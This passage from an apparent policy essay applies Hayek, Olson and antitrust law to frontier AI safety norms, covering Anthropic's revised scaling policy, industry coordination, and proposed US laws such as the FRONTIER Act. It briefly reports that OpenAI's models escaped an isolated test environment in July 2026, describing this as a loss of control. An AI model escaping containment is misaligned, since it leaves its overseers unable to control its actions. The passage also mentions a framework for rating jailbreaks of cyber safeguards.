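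In the testing game, a developer that tests alone loses 2.5, but each of its rivals still gains 1.5 from its caution. Anthropic, by contrast, claimed that pausing alone could make everyone less safe, which would turn the benefit to others into a loss. Whether this is right depends on how close the next developer is, how much less careful it would be, and how governments would react. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have pushed others to act, whereas a report that calls the risk too high while defending the launch will not have the same effect.

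Anthropic also acted before it had to. It acknowledged that no rival had yet put it in this position, but thought the situation likely enough to prepare for. In a repeated dilemma, expecting others to defect is enough to end cooperation.

### From an unconditional promise to a conditional one

The new policy has three promises that depend on competitors. The first two apply only to models that could take over or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams:

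- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as long as it needs to make a strong case that the risk is contained. It can stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models can make that case, it will match or exceed their protection, and delay until it can.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard at a similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

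The second promise resembles a convention, because Anthropic will hold back as long as the others do. But the incentives are still those of a prisoner's dilemma, because a developer can gain by going ahead while the others hold back. The promise also depends on every relevant competitor, so one careless developer in any country is enough to release Anthropic from it. Conditional promises can support cooperation only if other companies make them too and each can check what the others are doing.

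Some of Anthropic's promises remain unconditional. It promised to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse, and to publish a report on the overall risk from its models every three to six months. This led Williams and Freund to view the change more favourably. They thought it better to be honest about a promise the company probably wouldn't have kept, although they noted that Anthropic would still largely be assessing its own work. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, repeats Anthropic's argument about collective action almost word for word.

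### The critics

Critics replied that a promise which lapses when it becomes hard to keep was never worth much. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some had concluded no AI company's safety promises were worth anything. If that view spreads, it will undermine the new policy too, because competitors will hold back in return for Anthropic's conditional promise only if they believe it.

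The change could also encourage other companies to relax. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, which gives companies a reason to loosen their commitments further. Williams and Freund also worried that others would copy the weaker promise without the new reports. But Anthropic's escape clause had already made caution depend on competitors, and several other companies' frameworks measured risk against competitors in 2025.

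The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, made the criticism much more prominent on November 18th, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading. It organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*, whose signatories accused the company of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges". They called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and objected that it warns of self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement in favour of building AI as fast as possible.

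Anthropic published the new policy with a long explanation, so it seems wrong to say that it weakened its pledges "quietly". It did weaken them for future models, although Williams and Freund found that it had not lowered any existing protection.

The Center's announcement also accused Anthropic of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills, according to Constantin (2026) in *'Not a safe AI company'*. This charge bears directly on Anthropic's defence. A developer caught in the testing game should want a penalty of 2.5 that applies to everyone, itself included, because it would then get 3.5 instead of 0. If Anthropic believes that collective action is the obstacle, it has good reason to ask for binding rules. Williams and Freund thought that in early 2026 it was doing less to secure them than its own reasoning called for.

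Anthropic held back a model on its own nine months after it gave up its promise to do so. On 30 November, it delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking, and urged federal pauses in AI training (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could last longer if progress by January was not good enough.

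The delay is narrower than the pause Anthropic once promised. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a pause in general release, whereas the old policy also covered training. The delay may not have hurt Anthropic much commercially, since *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that its shares jumped on the news. If investors and customers reward a delay, a developer can make one alone without anyone enforcing it. It is still unclear what Anthropic would do if a pause threatened its lead.

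## Can norms be spontaneous when only a few firms make them?

When Anthropic delayed a model by six weeks in November 2026, its share price jumped, and every rival could rethink its own plans the same day. If one baker in Paris closes for six weeks, the city's supply of bread hardly changes. Most of Hayek's examples of spontaneous order are like the bakers, with so many people involved that no single choice matters much. Frontier AI has perhaps ten companies, and a critic can reasonably object that whatever ten companies produce is not a spontaneous order. The objection has three premises:

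1. The rules of a spontaneous order are general. Hayek wrote that they must apply to "an unknown and indeterminable number of persons and instances", whereas AI safety norms bind a few companies that anyone could list.
2. People in a spontaneous order cannot tell how their own conduct will change its rules. A frontier developer can see how its choices will shape the industry's norms.
3. Large groups depend on mutual adjustment because their members cannot all negotiate with one another. A few companies can simply agree.

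The critic concludes that the norms are a made order, much like the rules of a private club.

Hayek's definition of a cosmos does not specify a number of participants, and he said that even a small, simple order can be one. The fact that only a few firms make AI safety norms therefore does not by itself rule out a cosmos, but it does affect how much of his case for leaving a cosmos alone applies to AI developers.

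### Is a computing threshold a list of names in disguise?

Hayek's requirement of generality is looser than the objection implies. He accepted that a rule need not be the same for everyone, as long as it is the same for "whole classes of members not individually designated by name". A law for landlords or ships' captains qualifies. At first sight, a law like California's also qualifies, because it defines the class it covers by computation and revenue.

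The class is very small. Of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's summer index, six clearly exceed $500 million in revenue, counting their affiliates: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Alibaba. Amazon and Microsoft, which also train large models, easily exceed that threshold too. Few of these companies publish how much computation they use, so the number with the heavier duties is uncertain, but it is probably between five and ten. Illinois should provide a firmer figure when its registration begins in January 2027.

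California's legislators could have named most of these firms when they voted. American state courts have long dealt with laws that describe a class but fit only one member. Many state constitutions forbid laws made for a single city, and in the nineteenth century legislatures got around this by writing laws for cities within a population range that included only one. Courts learned to ask whether other cities could grow into the class.

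California's thresholds pass that test because a company that does not exist yet can enter the class by training a big enough model and earning enough money. The computing threshold stays fixed while computing gets cheaper, so more companies should cross it each year unless someone raises it. Hayek quotes the historian F. W. Maitland, who observed that a vast number of old English statutes laid down no general rule and dealt only with a particular case. The White House accord of September 2026 is much closer to that pattern, since it consists of promises by six named companies.

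In *The Constitution of Liberty*, Hayek (1960) proposed a further test for laws that single out a class. Such a law is acceptable if most people inside the class and most people outside it think the distinction is justified. If only insiders favour it, it is a privilege, and if only outsiders do, it is discrimination. SB 53 does fairly well on this test. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed, while OpenAI and Meta had preferred federal rules but gave the law a qualified welcome after Newsom signed it.

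The test is hard to apply to such a small class, though. A majority of seven companies is only four, and those four may support a law because it will burden the other three. The outsiders are also a mixed group, including the public that the law protects and the smaller developers that it exempts.

The objection still has some force even if the thresholds are general in form. Generality is valuable partly because legislators find it hard to play favourites when they do not know whom a rule will affect. California's legislators knew whom their rules would affect, at least for the first few years, and the companies knew exactly what each clause would cost them when they lobbied.

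### How much can one developer foresee?

Hayek reserved the word "society" for the wide spontaneous order, as distinct from smaller groups such as the tribe or clan, whose members at least sometimes "act under a central direction for common purposes". Frontier developers have no common leader, so they better fit his remark that a society may have a nucleus of closely related members at the centre of a looser and larger order. The developers read one another's system cards and hire one another's staff, and a much wider circle of customers, researchers and officials surrounds them.

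A member of such a nucleus has reason to think about the norm as well as its own product, because its choice could decide the norm. Suppose a norm is whatever most companies do, and each of a developer's rivals is equally likely to adopt a practice or reject it. With five developers, the other four split evenly in 6 of 16 cases, so the fifth decides the norm 37.5% of the time. With 101 developers, each would decide it about 8% of the time, and with a million and one, about 0.08%.

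A firm can have a good chance of deciding the norm without knowing what will happen next. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, but few developers followed its example. Anthropic's safety framework spread widely, but most of the companies that copied the idea left out its demanding parts.

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a larger attempt to shape the industry by publishing an essay asking all developers to slow down. *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reported that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) called this a rare moment of agreement but noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration. According to *An ‘AI OPEC’ is unlikely* (Hoffman, 2026), Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not want to take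 part in any such arrangement.

In November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported one group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before. Amodei may well have foreseen who would agree with the essay, but it was much harder to predict what the companies, including Anthropic, would then do.

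The premise about foresight is therefore about half right. Developers consider the norm when they act, whereas Hayek's users of tin could economise without knowing or caring who else was doing so. But developers choose among norms without knowing which parts their rivals will keep.

### The arithmetic of small numbers

A small group can also lose a norm by accident. Suppose that in each round of new models every company has a 10% chance of departing from a norm, perhaps because of a rushed launch, and that these lapses are independent. With five companies, the chance that at least three depart in the same round is about 0.86%.

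| Companies | Departures that make a majority | Chance in one round | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.8% | 36 rounds |
| 5 | 3 | 0.86% | 117 rounds |
| 9 | 5 | 0.09% | about 1,100 rounds |
| 101 | 51 | about 10⁻²⁴ | longer than the age of the universe, at any realistic pace |

With four rounds a year, a majority in a group of three companies would abandon the norm by chance about once in nine years, and a majority in a group of five about once in 29 years. This matters most for conventions, because once most companies have departed from one, the rest have a reason to join them, and the accidental departure can become the new norm.

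The 0.1 is only an illustration, and the assumption of independence is probably wrong, because developers respond to the same events, such as a rival's launch or a change of government. Suppose that one round in fifty brings a shared pressure that raises every company's chance of departing to 0.6. A majority of five then departs in about 2.2% of rounds and a majority of 101 in about 2.0%, so having more companies adds almost no protection. For AI norms, the number of developers may matter less than how similar their circumstances are.

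The economist H. Peyton Young studied the long-run effects of such accidents in *The Evolution of Conventions* (1993). In his model, people meet repeatedly in situations where each wants to match the other. Each person usually looks at a sample of what others have done recently and chooses whatever would have worked best against it, but occasionally does something else by mistake or as an experiment. Under fairly mild conditions, the population settles into a convention that nobody planned. It may keep that convention for a long time, until enough mistakes happen together to move it to another. If mistakes are rare, the population spends almost all its time in the convention that takes the most mistakes to displace.

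In the earlier example of reporting formats, five developers used a format worth 1 for each rival they matched, although a format worth 1.5 was available. If two of them switch by accident, the others gain by following. Going back would take at least three accidents. If each developer has a 10% chance of a mistake, two or more switch together in about 8% of rounds, and three or more in less than 1%. The group will therefore probably find the better format fairly soon and mostly keep it. With 101 developers, 41 would have to switch by accident, which has a chance of less than one in a trillion.

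In Young's model, a convention can form in a small group without a designer. Small groups are less likely than large ones to get stuck with a bad convention, but they can also lose a good one more easily. The convention that lasts longest isn't always the one that would be best if everyone followed it, because people who are unsure what others will do also favour safe choices. A demanding safety norm that is worth following only if every developer follows it would therefore be fragile. The model also includes only the players' gains, not the convention's effects on anyone else.

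The players in Young's model do not plan ahead, which is hard to believe of frontier developers. A company that knew two firms switching would be enough to change the norm could call one rival and agree to switch together.

### Agreeing through an organisation

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups find it easier to act together. In what Olson called a privileged group, at least one member gains so much from a shared benefit that it will provide it alone. An intermediate group has no such member, but is small enough for everyone to notice who contributes. A latent group is so large that nobody notices who contributes, so members do so only if they get a separate reward or face a penalty.

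The five developers in the earlier testing dilemma are an intermediate group. None would pay 4 for a test that brings it 1.5, but each could see what the others were doing. Olson thought such groups might or might not secure the benefit, and would need some coordination or organisation to do so.

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an organisation for developers, in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Forum. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists a board with one executive from each of the six firms and nobody from xAI, Mistral or any Chinese developer. Members must be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, have a record of work on safety, and intend to contribute.

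The Forum's operating revenue was $3 million in its 2025 financial year, which is tiny beside its members' budgets. Its output is still considerable:

- It publishes briefs and technical reports on how to write thresholds, run evaluations and use outside assessors.
- In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities.
- It now manages a $12 million research fund, which its founders and several philanthropists paid for. One grantee was SecureBio, for the virology test that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all used in 2025.
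- Its latest project, in the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, is a shared scale for how serious it is when someone gets round a model's cyber safeguards. Anyone can comment on it until 21 December 2026.

The Forum is plainly a taxis, but its members' norms are not necessarily one too. The annual report describes no power to make a member adopt any of these documents, and the members still define their thresholds differently. A brief from May 2025 describes an emerging consensus on when a model's biological abilities call for more assessment or stronger safeguards. The brief partly articulates what members were already doing, but when six companies state a consensus in writing, it also becomes harder for any of them to leave it.

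Companies cooperate most readily when they all benefit commercially. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three rivals were sharing information through the Forum to detect attempts by Chinese competitors to copy their models. This protects their revenue, and no member would want to be left out. An agreement to test for longer or launch later requires each company to give something up.

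### Where competition law draws the line

American courts have faced a similar question about spontaneous order for more than a century. Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, but a company may watch its rivals and copy them. So courts often have to decide whether a few companies agreed or merely adjusted to one another.

Scholars have disagreed about whether this distinction makes sense in a small industry. In 1962 the law professor Donald Turner argued that a company that takes account of its few rivals in setting prices is behaving rationally, and that a court could hardly order it to stop. Richard Posner replied in 1969 that companies that keep prices high in this way have in effect reached an agreement and could be punished for it. In 2015 Posner, by then a judge, ruled in favour of four mobile-phone companies that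 had raised their prices for text messages, because following one another's prices is not illegal without an actual agreement. On this reading of the law, even four companies can produce a pattern that none of them arranged.

Outsiders may be unable to tell a spontaneous norm from an arranged one. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, August 2026) compared the frontier to a motor race under a caution flag, with everyone slowing down despite having no formal agreement. A month later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The apparent mutual adjustment may have been partly arranged, or the slowdown may have begun before the talks.

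On 18 September, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI (as SpaceXAI) and Google under the Sherman Act, alleging an illegal agreement. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) noted the possible harm to paying subscribers. According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the complaint cites no leaked emails or secret witnesses. It alleges that the companies made their agreement entirely in public, with Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. Amodei had written that some safety talks would need a narrow waiver from competition law, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the company would not wait for one. The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety worries are fake, but they use both remarks as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk.

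Genuine safety concerns may not be a defence under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that price competition would lead to careless work and endanger the public, but the Court held that competitors cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. An agreement among AI companies to delay new models looks uncomfortably similar. An agreement on how to report a test seems much safer legally, because it leaves the companies free to compete on the models themselves.

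Interested firms can manipulate even technical standards. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit feared that a widely used fire-safety code would approve plastic conduit. They recruited new members to pack the standards body's annual meeting and won the vote 394 to 390. In 1988, the Supreme Court held that they were not immune from competition law.

That history explains some of the resistance to a special exemption for AI developers. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, described a July 2026 bill by Senators Banks (Republican) and Schiff (Democrat) that would create a narrow exemption for sharing information about threats. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the large companies' request for an exemption a ruse. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, also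 saw commercial motives behind the proposal to slow down.

Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many wanted guidance and suggested that the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission tell companies in advance whether it would object to a particular plan. One expert preferred guidance because relying on existing principles alone might lead officials and courts to trade off competition against safety, which the engineers' case arguably forbids. Miller argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

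Advance guidance seems better than an exemption, because officials can withdraw it if companies abuse it. An exemption that few besides the largest developers want would also come close to a privilege by Hayek's test of who favours a distinction.

Even a few companies are therefore not free to agree on everything. They can agree on formats and on sharing warnings, but an agreement on the pace of development, which matters more, could cost them triple damages. Competition law keeps the developers from becoming a single organisation, but it also blocks one way to end a race between them.

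### Who else takes part?

Another reply is that the objection counts only the companies that follow the norms, when many other people help make them. The strength of this reply depends on the evidence that these people have had an effect.

Employees have helped shape these norms. In May 2024 journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI soon gave up the practice and released former employees from the promise. The next month thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked all frontier companies to do the same. SB 53 later protected staff who report catastrophic risks.

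Evaluators also have a good claim to have helped make the norms, since the team that became METR helped develop the idea of a safety framework. Developers of downloadable models have a good claim too. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which showed users its full reasoning. Within weeks OpenAI was showing more of its own models' reasoning, and Altman had said the company needed a different approach to open models. OpenAI released its open model gpt-oss that August.

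Customers have changed norms mainly to protect themselves. In March 2023, after complaints from software developers, OpenAI stopped using data from its paid API to train models unless the customer opted in. There is less evidence that customers have made any firm test its models longer for biological weapons risks, which fall on everybody.

Insurers could demand safer AI practices, as fire insurers did in the early days of electricity, but so far many have avoided covering AI risks. From January 2026, American insurers could use standard wording to exclude harm caused by generative AI from ordinary business policies.

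Many people outside the companies therefore help make the norms that bind the companies, which weakens the objection. But those who succeeded in shaping the norms mostly had something the companies wanted, such as scarce skills or their business as customers, or had a rival product. Members of the public who might die in a catastrophe have nothing comparable to withhold. They are a latent group in Olson's sense, while the companies are few enough to organise.

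### Orders that grow and do harm

Hayek knew that the stronger party could shape even a rule that nobody had designed. His examples were the law between masters and servants, landlords and tenants, creditors and debtors, and, in modern times, "organized business and its customers". In the first two areas, nearly all the judges had come from one side.

Frontier AI has a similar imbalance. The people who decide whether a model has crossed a threshold mostly work for the company that built it, and outside evaluators usually need the company's permission to examine it. One of the Forum's briefs sets out its members' early thinking on which biological test results the public should see, which only trusted experts should see, and which should stay private. These distinctions may all be justified, since some results could help an attacker, but the companies are deciding how much outsiders may know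 about the companies' own products.

Hayek thought that the one-sided rules he discussed had grown without being designed, but that they were unjust and someone should correct them without simply tilting them the other way. The power of a few companies is therefore only weak evidence that somebody arranged the norms rather than that they grew out of people's adjustments, and better evidence that the norms may be bad.

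Nona Martin and Virgil Storr argue in *On Perverse Emergent Orders* (2008) that an order, such as a mob, can emerge without a designer and still be socially destructive. Wood, Murtazashvili and Madison (2025) apply this idea to AI in *An emergent order perspective on governance of generative AI*. They think generative AI itself developed much like a beneficial emergent order but can strengthen perverse ones, such as conspiracy networks and violent militias, by making persuasive material cheaper to produce. They favour soft law and private governance within a federal structure, because these can restrain the harm without stopping useful experiments.

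That division may be too favorable to the developers, because competition between them can also have perverse results. Suppose five developers each test new models for ten weeks, and a developer gains customers if it launches a week before the others and loses them if it launches a week after. In each round, every developer tests for one week less than the shortest period it saw in the previous round, until all of them reach two weeks and are afraid to go lower. They still launch at the same time, so none has gained customers, but each has cut its testing by four-fifths.

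Every step made sense for the company that took it, and nobody planned or agreed to the result. That result fits Hayek's definition of order very well, because each developer can predict almost exactly what the others will do. But the same habit of matching rivals could also take all five from two weeks of testing back to ten, if customers and investors consistently rewarded the developer that tested longest.

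## What should be legislated and what left to practice?

A legislature could stop developers from cutting their testing from ten weeks to two by making ten weeks compulsory. To do this well, it would have to know that ten weeks was about right and would remain so for next year's models. Writers on AI policy disagree about how much of this a government can know and how harmful a mistake would be. Most favour restraint, private governance, compulsory disclosure, binding duties or some mixture of these.

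### Four approaches

Advocates of restraint start from what governments do not know. The International Center for Law and Economics' *Artificial Intelligence, Natural Ignorance* (2026) argues that neither Congress nor the states could regulate AI well, and that policymakers in Washington debate which of them should do it without asking whether either could. The Center thinks regulators do not know what AI should become, and that even if they did, politics would steadily turn limited oversight into expansive control.

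Sternberg (2025), in *Spontaneous Order*, makes the general case against regulation without applying it to AI. She argues that governments are bad at correcting their mistakes, because laws are hard to pass, bureaucracies are slow to change, and the rule of law requires rules to stay stable.

Perhaps the best argument for legislative restraint is Hayek's. A restriction's intended effect is usually near and visible, but nobody sees what unknown people would have done without it. Officials who judge each restriction on its merits will therefore approve too many. If a government delays a model's release by three months, people will discuss the cyberattacks the delay may have prevented, but not the drug that a small laboratory would have found with the model's help.

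Supporters of private governance accept that developers need rules, but want private bodies to write most of them. Wood, Murtazashvili and Madison hold a similar view and favour soft law (standards and guidance that no court enforces). A private body can revise a standard in weeks, and if several bodies compete, a bad standard need not bind everyone. A central regulator would probably adapt more slowly during the years when AI is changing fastest.

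Developers need a reason to submit to a private body, though. SB 813, a 2025 California bill, would have given them a defence against some lawsuits if they held a certificate from a state-approved private certifier.

Supporters of compulsory disclosure want the law to make companies reveal what they are doing and let someone check it, but leave the choice of methods to the companies. California's statute works roughly like this, and the Carnegie Endowment's report defends it on those grounds. A government does not need to know how to make a model safe to demand evidence that the developer has tried. If it demands the wrong evidence, it creates some unnecessary paperwork, which is a less serious mistake than requiring the wrong safeguard.

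Supporters of binding duties reply that a company can disclose everything and still do something reckless. Americans for Responsible Innovation argues that there are no real standards if companies define safety for themselves. It wants the government to examine each developer from the outset by testing models and inspecting safety practices. It also wants the government to have an emergency power, subject to prompt court review, for threats the standards don't yet cover. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the group says the government has to begin this work itself because no independent market in private assurance exists yet. Private inspectors could take over later, with the government's approval.

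Binding duties can also serve developers' own interests. If each company wants to test for longer but would fall behind its competitors by doing so alone, a duty on all of them lets each take the extra time.

Some proposals fall in between. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines the blueprint for federal law that OpenAI published in June 2026. The blueprint would require testing before release but would not let the government block a model that did badly.

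### The bills in Congress

The most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which expands the section of the June draft on frontier models. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, noted that seven weeks from draft to bill is fast for Congress.

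Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of developer, each with the duties of the tiers below it:

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a transparency report with each model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development, over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year |
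| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development, over three years | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed private verifier |

Much of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is California's law with stronger enforcement. Developers would still choose their own risk thresholds, but a new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for frameworks and review them every year. That would close the gap critics found in California's law, under which a company can publish a framework that commits it to almost nothing. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation per day, so a six-week breach could cost $42 million, compared with $1 million in California.

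The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model in an emergency, so it combines compulsory disclosure with part of the binding-duties approach. In exchange, it would stop states from imposing their own duties on the same subjects. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes independent auditing of AI, had concerns about the June draft but praised the new bill's "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases.

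Other members of Congress want more direct control. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes a bill that would require developers to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their most advanced models, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so.

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would go further still. According to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), it would create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge that decision in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*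 (2026) added that the commerce secretary might be able to ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps. The negotiators had not agreed on who should run the safety tests and had not published any text.

None of these bills had become law by early December. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists that bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee since July. In *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in late September that the Senate talks had stalled and any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

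They will do so in a different Congress, because Democrats won both chambers (Smith, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, 2026). But President Trump can veto bills, and Congress needs two-thirds of each chamber to override him. Londono, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, expects this to favour light-touch rules (*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, 2026). That seems likely for legislation, although the Trump administration reportedly intervened more forcefully when it told OpenAI whom it could give GPT-5.6 to.

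### What Hayek had against commands

The International Center for Law and Economics draws on the Austrian school of economics, to which Hayek belonged, but its conclusion is stronger than his. Hayek thought people could improve a spontaneous order by revising the general rules it rests on, and could supplement its results through organisations, which would presumably include government institutes that test models. He ruled out specific commands that stop people from using their own knowledge for their own purposes.

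Hayek concluded that isolated commands can never improve a spontaneous order and must disrupt it, because every action in such an order depends on many others. Suppose a town council that knows only that bread is expensive orders one baker at the weekly market to sell it at half price. The baker knows the cost of flour and the wages at the stall, and responds by baking less. Some shoppers arrive to find the bread gone, the baker next door raises prices, and the miller sells less flour. If the council had instead changed a rule for every stall, such as the opening hours, each trader could have worked out how to respond.

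Hayek also thought that law which has grown out of practice sometimes needs a legislature to correct it. Such law can correct itself too slowly, or it can reach an impasse, as when judges cannot turn back from the direction case law has taken. AI developers face a different impasse. Each can see that less testing is worse for everyone, but none can risk being the first to test for longer. The argument for legislation still applies, because in both cases the people who follow the rule cannot change it by acting separately.

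The slowness of practice is harder to assess, because legislatures are slow too. After the accidents of July 2026, Anthropic had new rules for its testing partners by the end of August. The FRONTIER Act was in committee then and was still there in December. Hayek expected legislatures to change rules faster, but he was comparing them with case law, which develops one lawsuit at a time. A handful of companies alarmed by the same events can evidently move much faster than courts or legislatures. Practice is slow mainly where companies would lose something by changing and nothing has alarmed them yet.

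### One command: block this model

The Washington Examiner opinion piece *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate — and a bipartisan solution* describes a public dispute between the US government and Anthropic over whether one of the company's products was too dangerous to sell. The government cited national security. Anthropic answered that rival models could do the same thing and that officials had shown almost none of their evidence.

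Hayek's argument applies well to an order of this kind. Officials may know that a model did alarmingly well in a test, but they know little about who uses it or what those people will do without it. Some would move to a rival's model with the same ability, and others might download one with weaker safeguards, so the order could reduce the danger or only move it somewhere less visible. A company that was using the model to repair its software would have to stop halfway.

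The objection is weaker if the command enforces an existing rule. A court that orders a factory to stop poisoning a river also issues a specific command, but it applies a rule that binds every factory and that the owner could have known. The strength of the objection therefore depends on whether the developer could have known beforehand what would get a model blocked, and whether a rival with a similar model would receive the same order.

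The methods of blocking a model differ a good deal by that standard. An informal request from the White House, with no published criterion, is about as isolated as a command can be. A duty of care is a general rule, although a vague one, and the Senate draft would let a court decide what that duty requires.

The FRONTIER Act has the most elaborate procedure. To issue an order restricting a model, the Secretary of Commerce would have to state in writing why the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk and what would get the order lifted. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. No federal official could restrict a model for imminent catastrophic risk on any other grounds or by any other procedure.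 So a statute that creates a power to block models could leave the government with less arbitrary power than it uses now.

The procedure still leaves much to the Secretary's judgement, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk only as one that is "present or impending". Hayek's model constitution suggests a further safeguard, since it gives emergency powers to someone other than the body that declares the emergency. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would do both. A licensed verifier must refer a model to the Secretary within 72 hours of finding an imminent risk, but the Secretary can act without a referral. Requiring a referral, or the agreement of another independent body, would be a modest change.

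Hayek's two reasons for legislation, that case law can reach an impasse and that it changes slowly, give little support for blocking a particular model. An impasse is a reason to make a new rule for everyone, such as a minimum period of testing. Slowness supports a block only in an emergency, when there is no time to write a rule. That is a reason to have the power to block models but to use it rarely.

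### One general rule: report serious incidents

A duty to report serious incidents meets Hayek's criteria much better. It does not prescribe how a developer builds, tests or sells a model. It also applies to companies that do not exist yet, and the reports add to what everyone else knows.

Practice alone has supplied some of this information. OpenAI and Anthropic both chose to disclose their accidents of July 2026, and Anthropic used OpenAI's account to design a new test. But a company that discloses an accident gets bad publicity for information that helps its rivals. Companies will therefore disclose less than would be useful to them as a group, and the least careful company has the most to hide. A legislature can end this kind of impasse by requiring every company to report its accidents.

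Regulators also learn things from reports that they would not have thought to ask about. The Institute for Law and AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* argues that a regulator cannot enforce rules against dangers it has no way of learning about, and that reporting duties help. The Institute also warns that the European duty depends heavily on the definition of a serious incident.

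The American laws show how much the definition matters. California's law probably did not cover the July accidents, because nobody was hurt. The FRONTIER Act would count a loss of control even if it hurt nobody. OpenAI's models escaped from an isolated environment, which looks like a loss of control by any ordinary meaning. Anthropic's case is less clear, because its models had internet access from the start and did not escape from anything. The bill does not define loss of control, so a regulator or a court would have to decide whether either case counts.

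A badly designed reporting duty could make matters worse by discouraging monitoring. Suppose two developers each have ten serious incidents in a year. One monitors its models closely and reports the nine incidents it finds. The other hardly looks, finds one and reports it. If regulators and journalists simply count reports, the careful developer will appear nine times as dangerous as the careless one, and its managers may see less reason to pay for monitoring.

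Aviation has partly solved this problem by letting American pilots report their own mistakes, since 1976, to a confidential system that NASA runs. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. Legislators could give AI developers similar protection and have the annual auditor check how hard a company looks for incidents.

### Is the knowledge really dispersed?

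Hayek's argument about knowledge concerns facts scattered among many people. But a few developers hold much of what a regulator needs to know about frontier models, including test results, transcripts of accidents and records of how people try to misuse their products. They already write much of this down, so a legislature can require them to hand it over, which no one could have required of the millions of buyers and sellers Hayek described.

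Regulators do not know what AI should become. They would need that knowledge to direct its development, but they can ask for a list of accidents without it.

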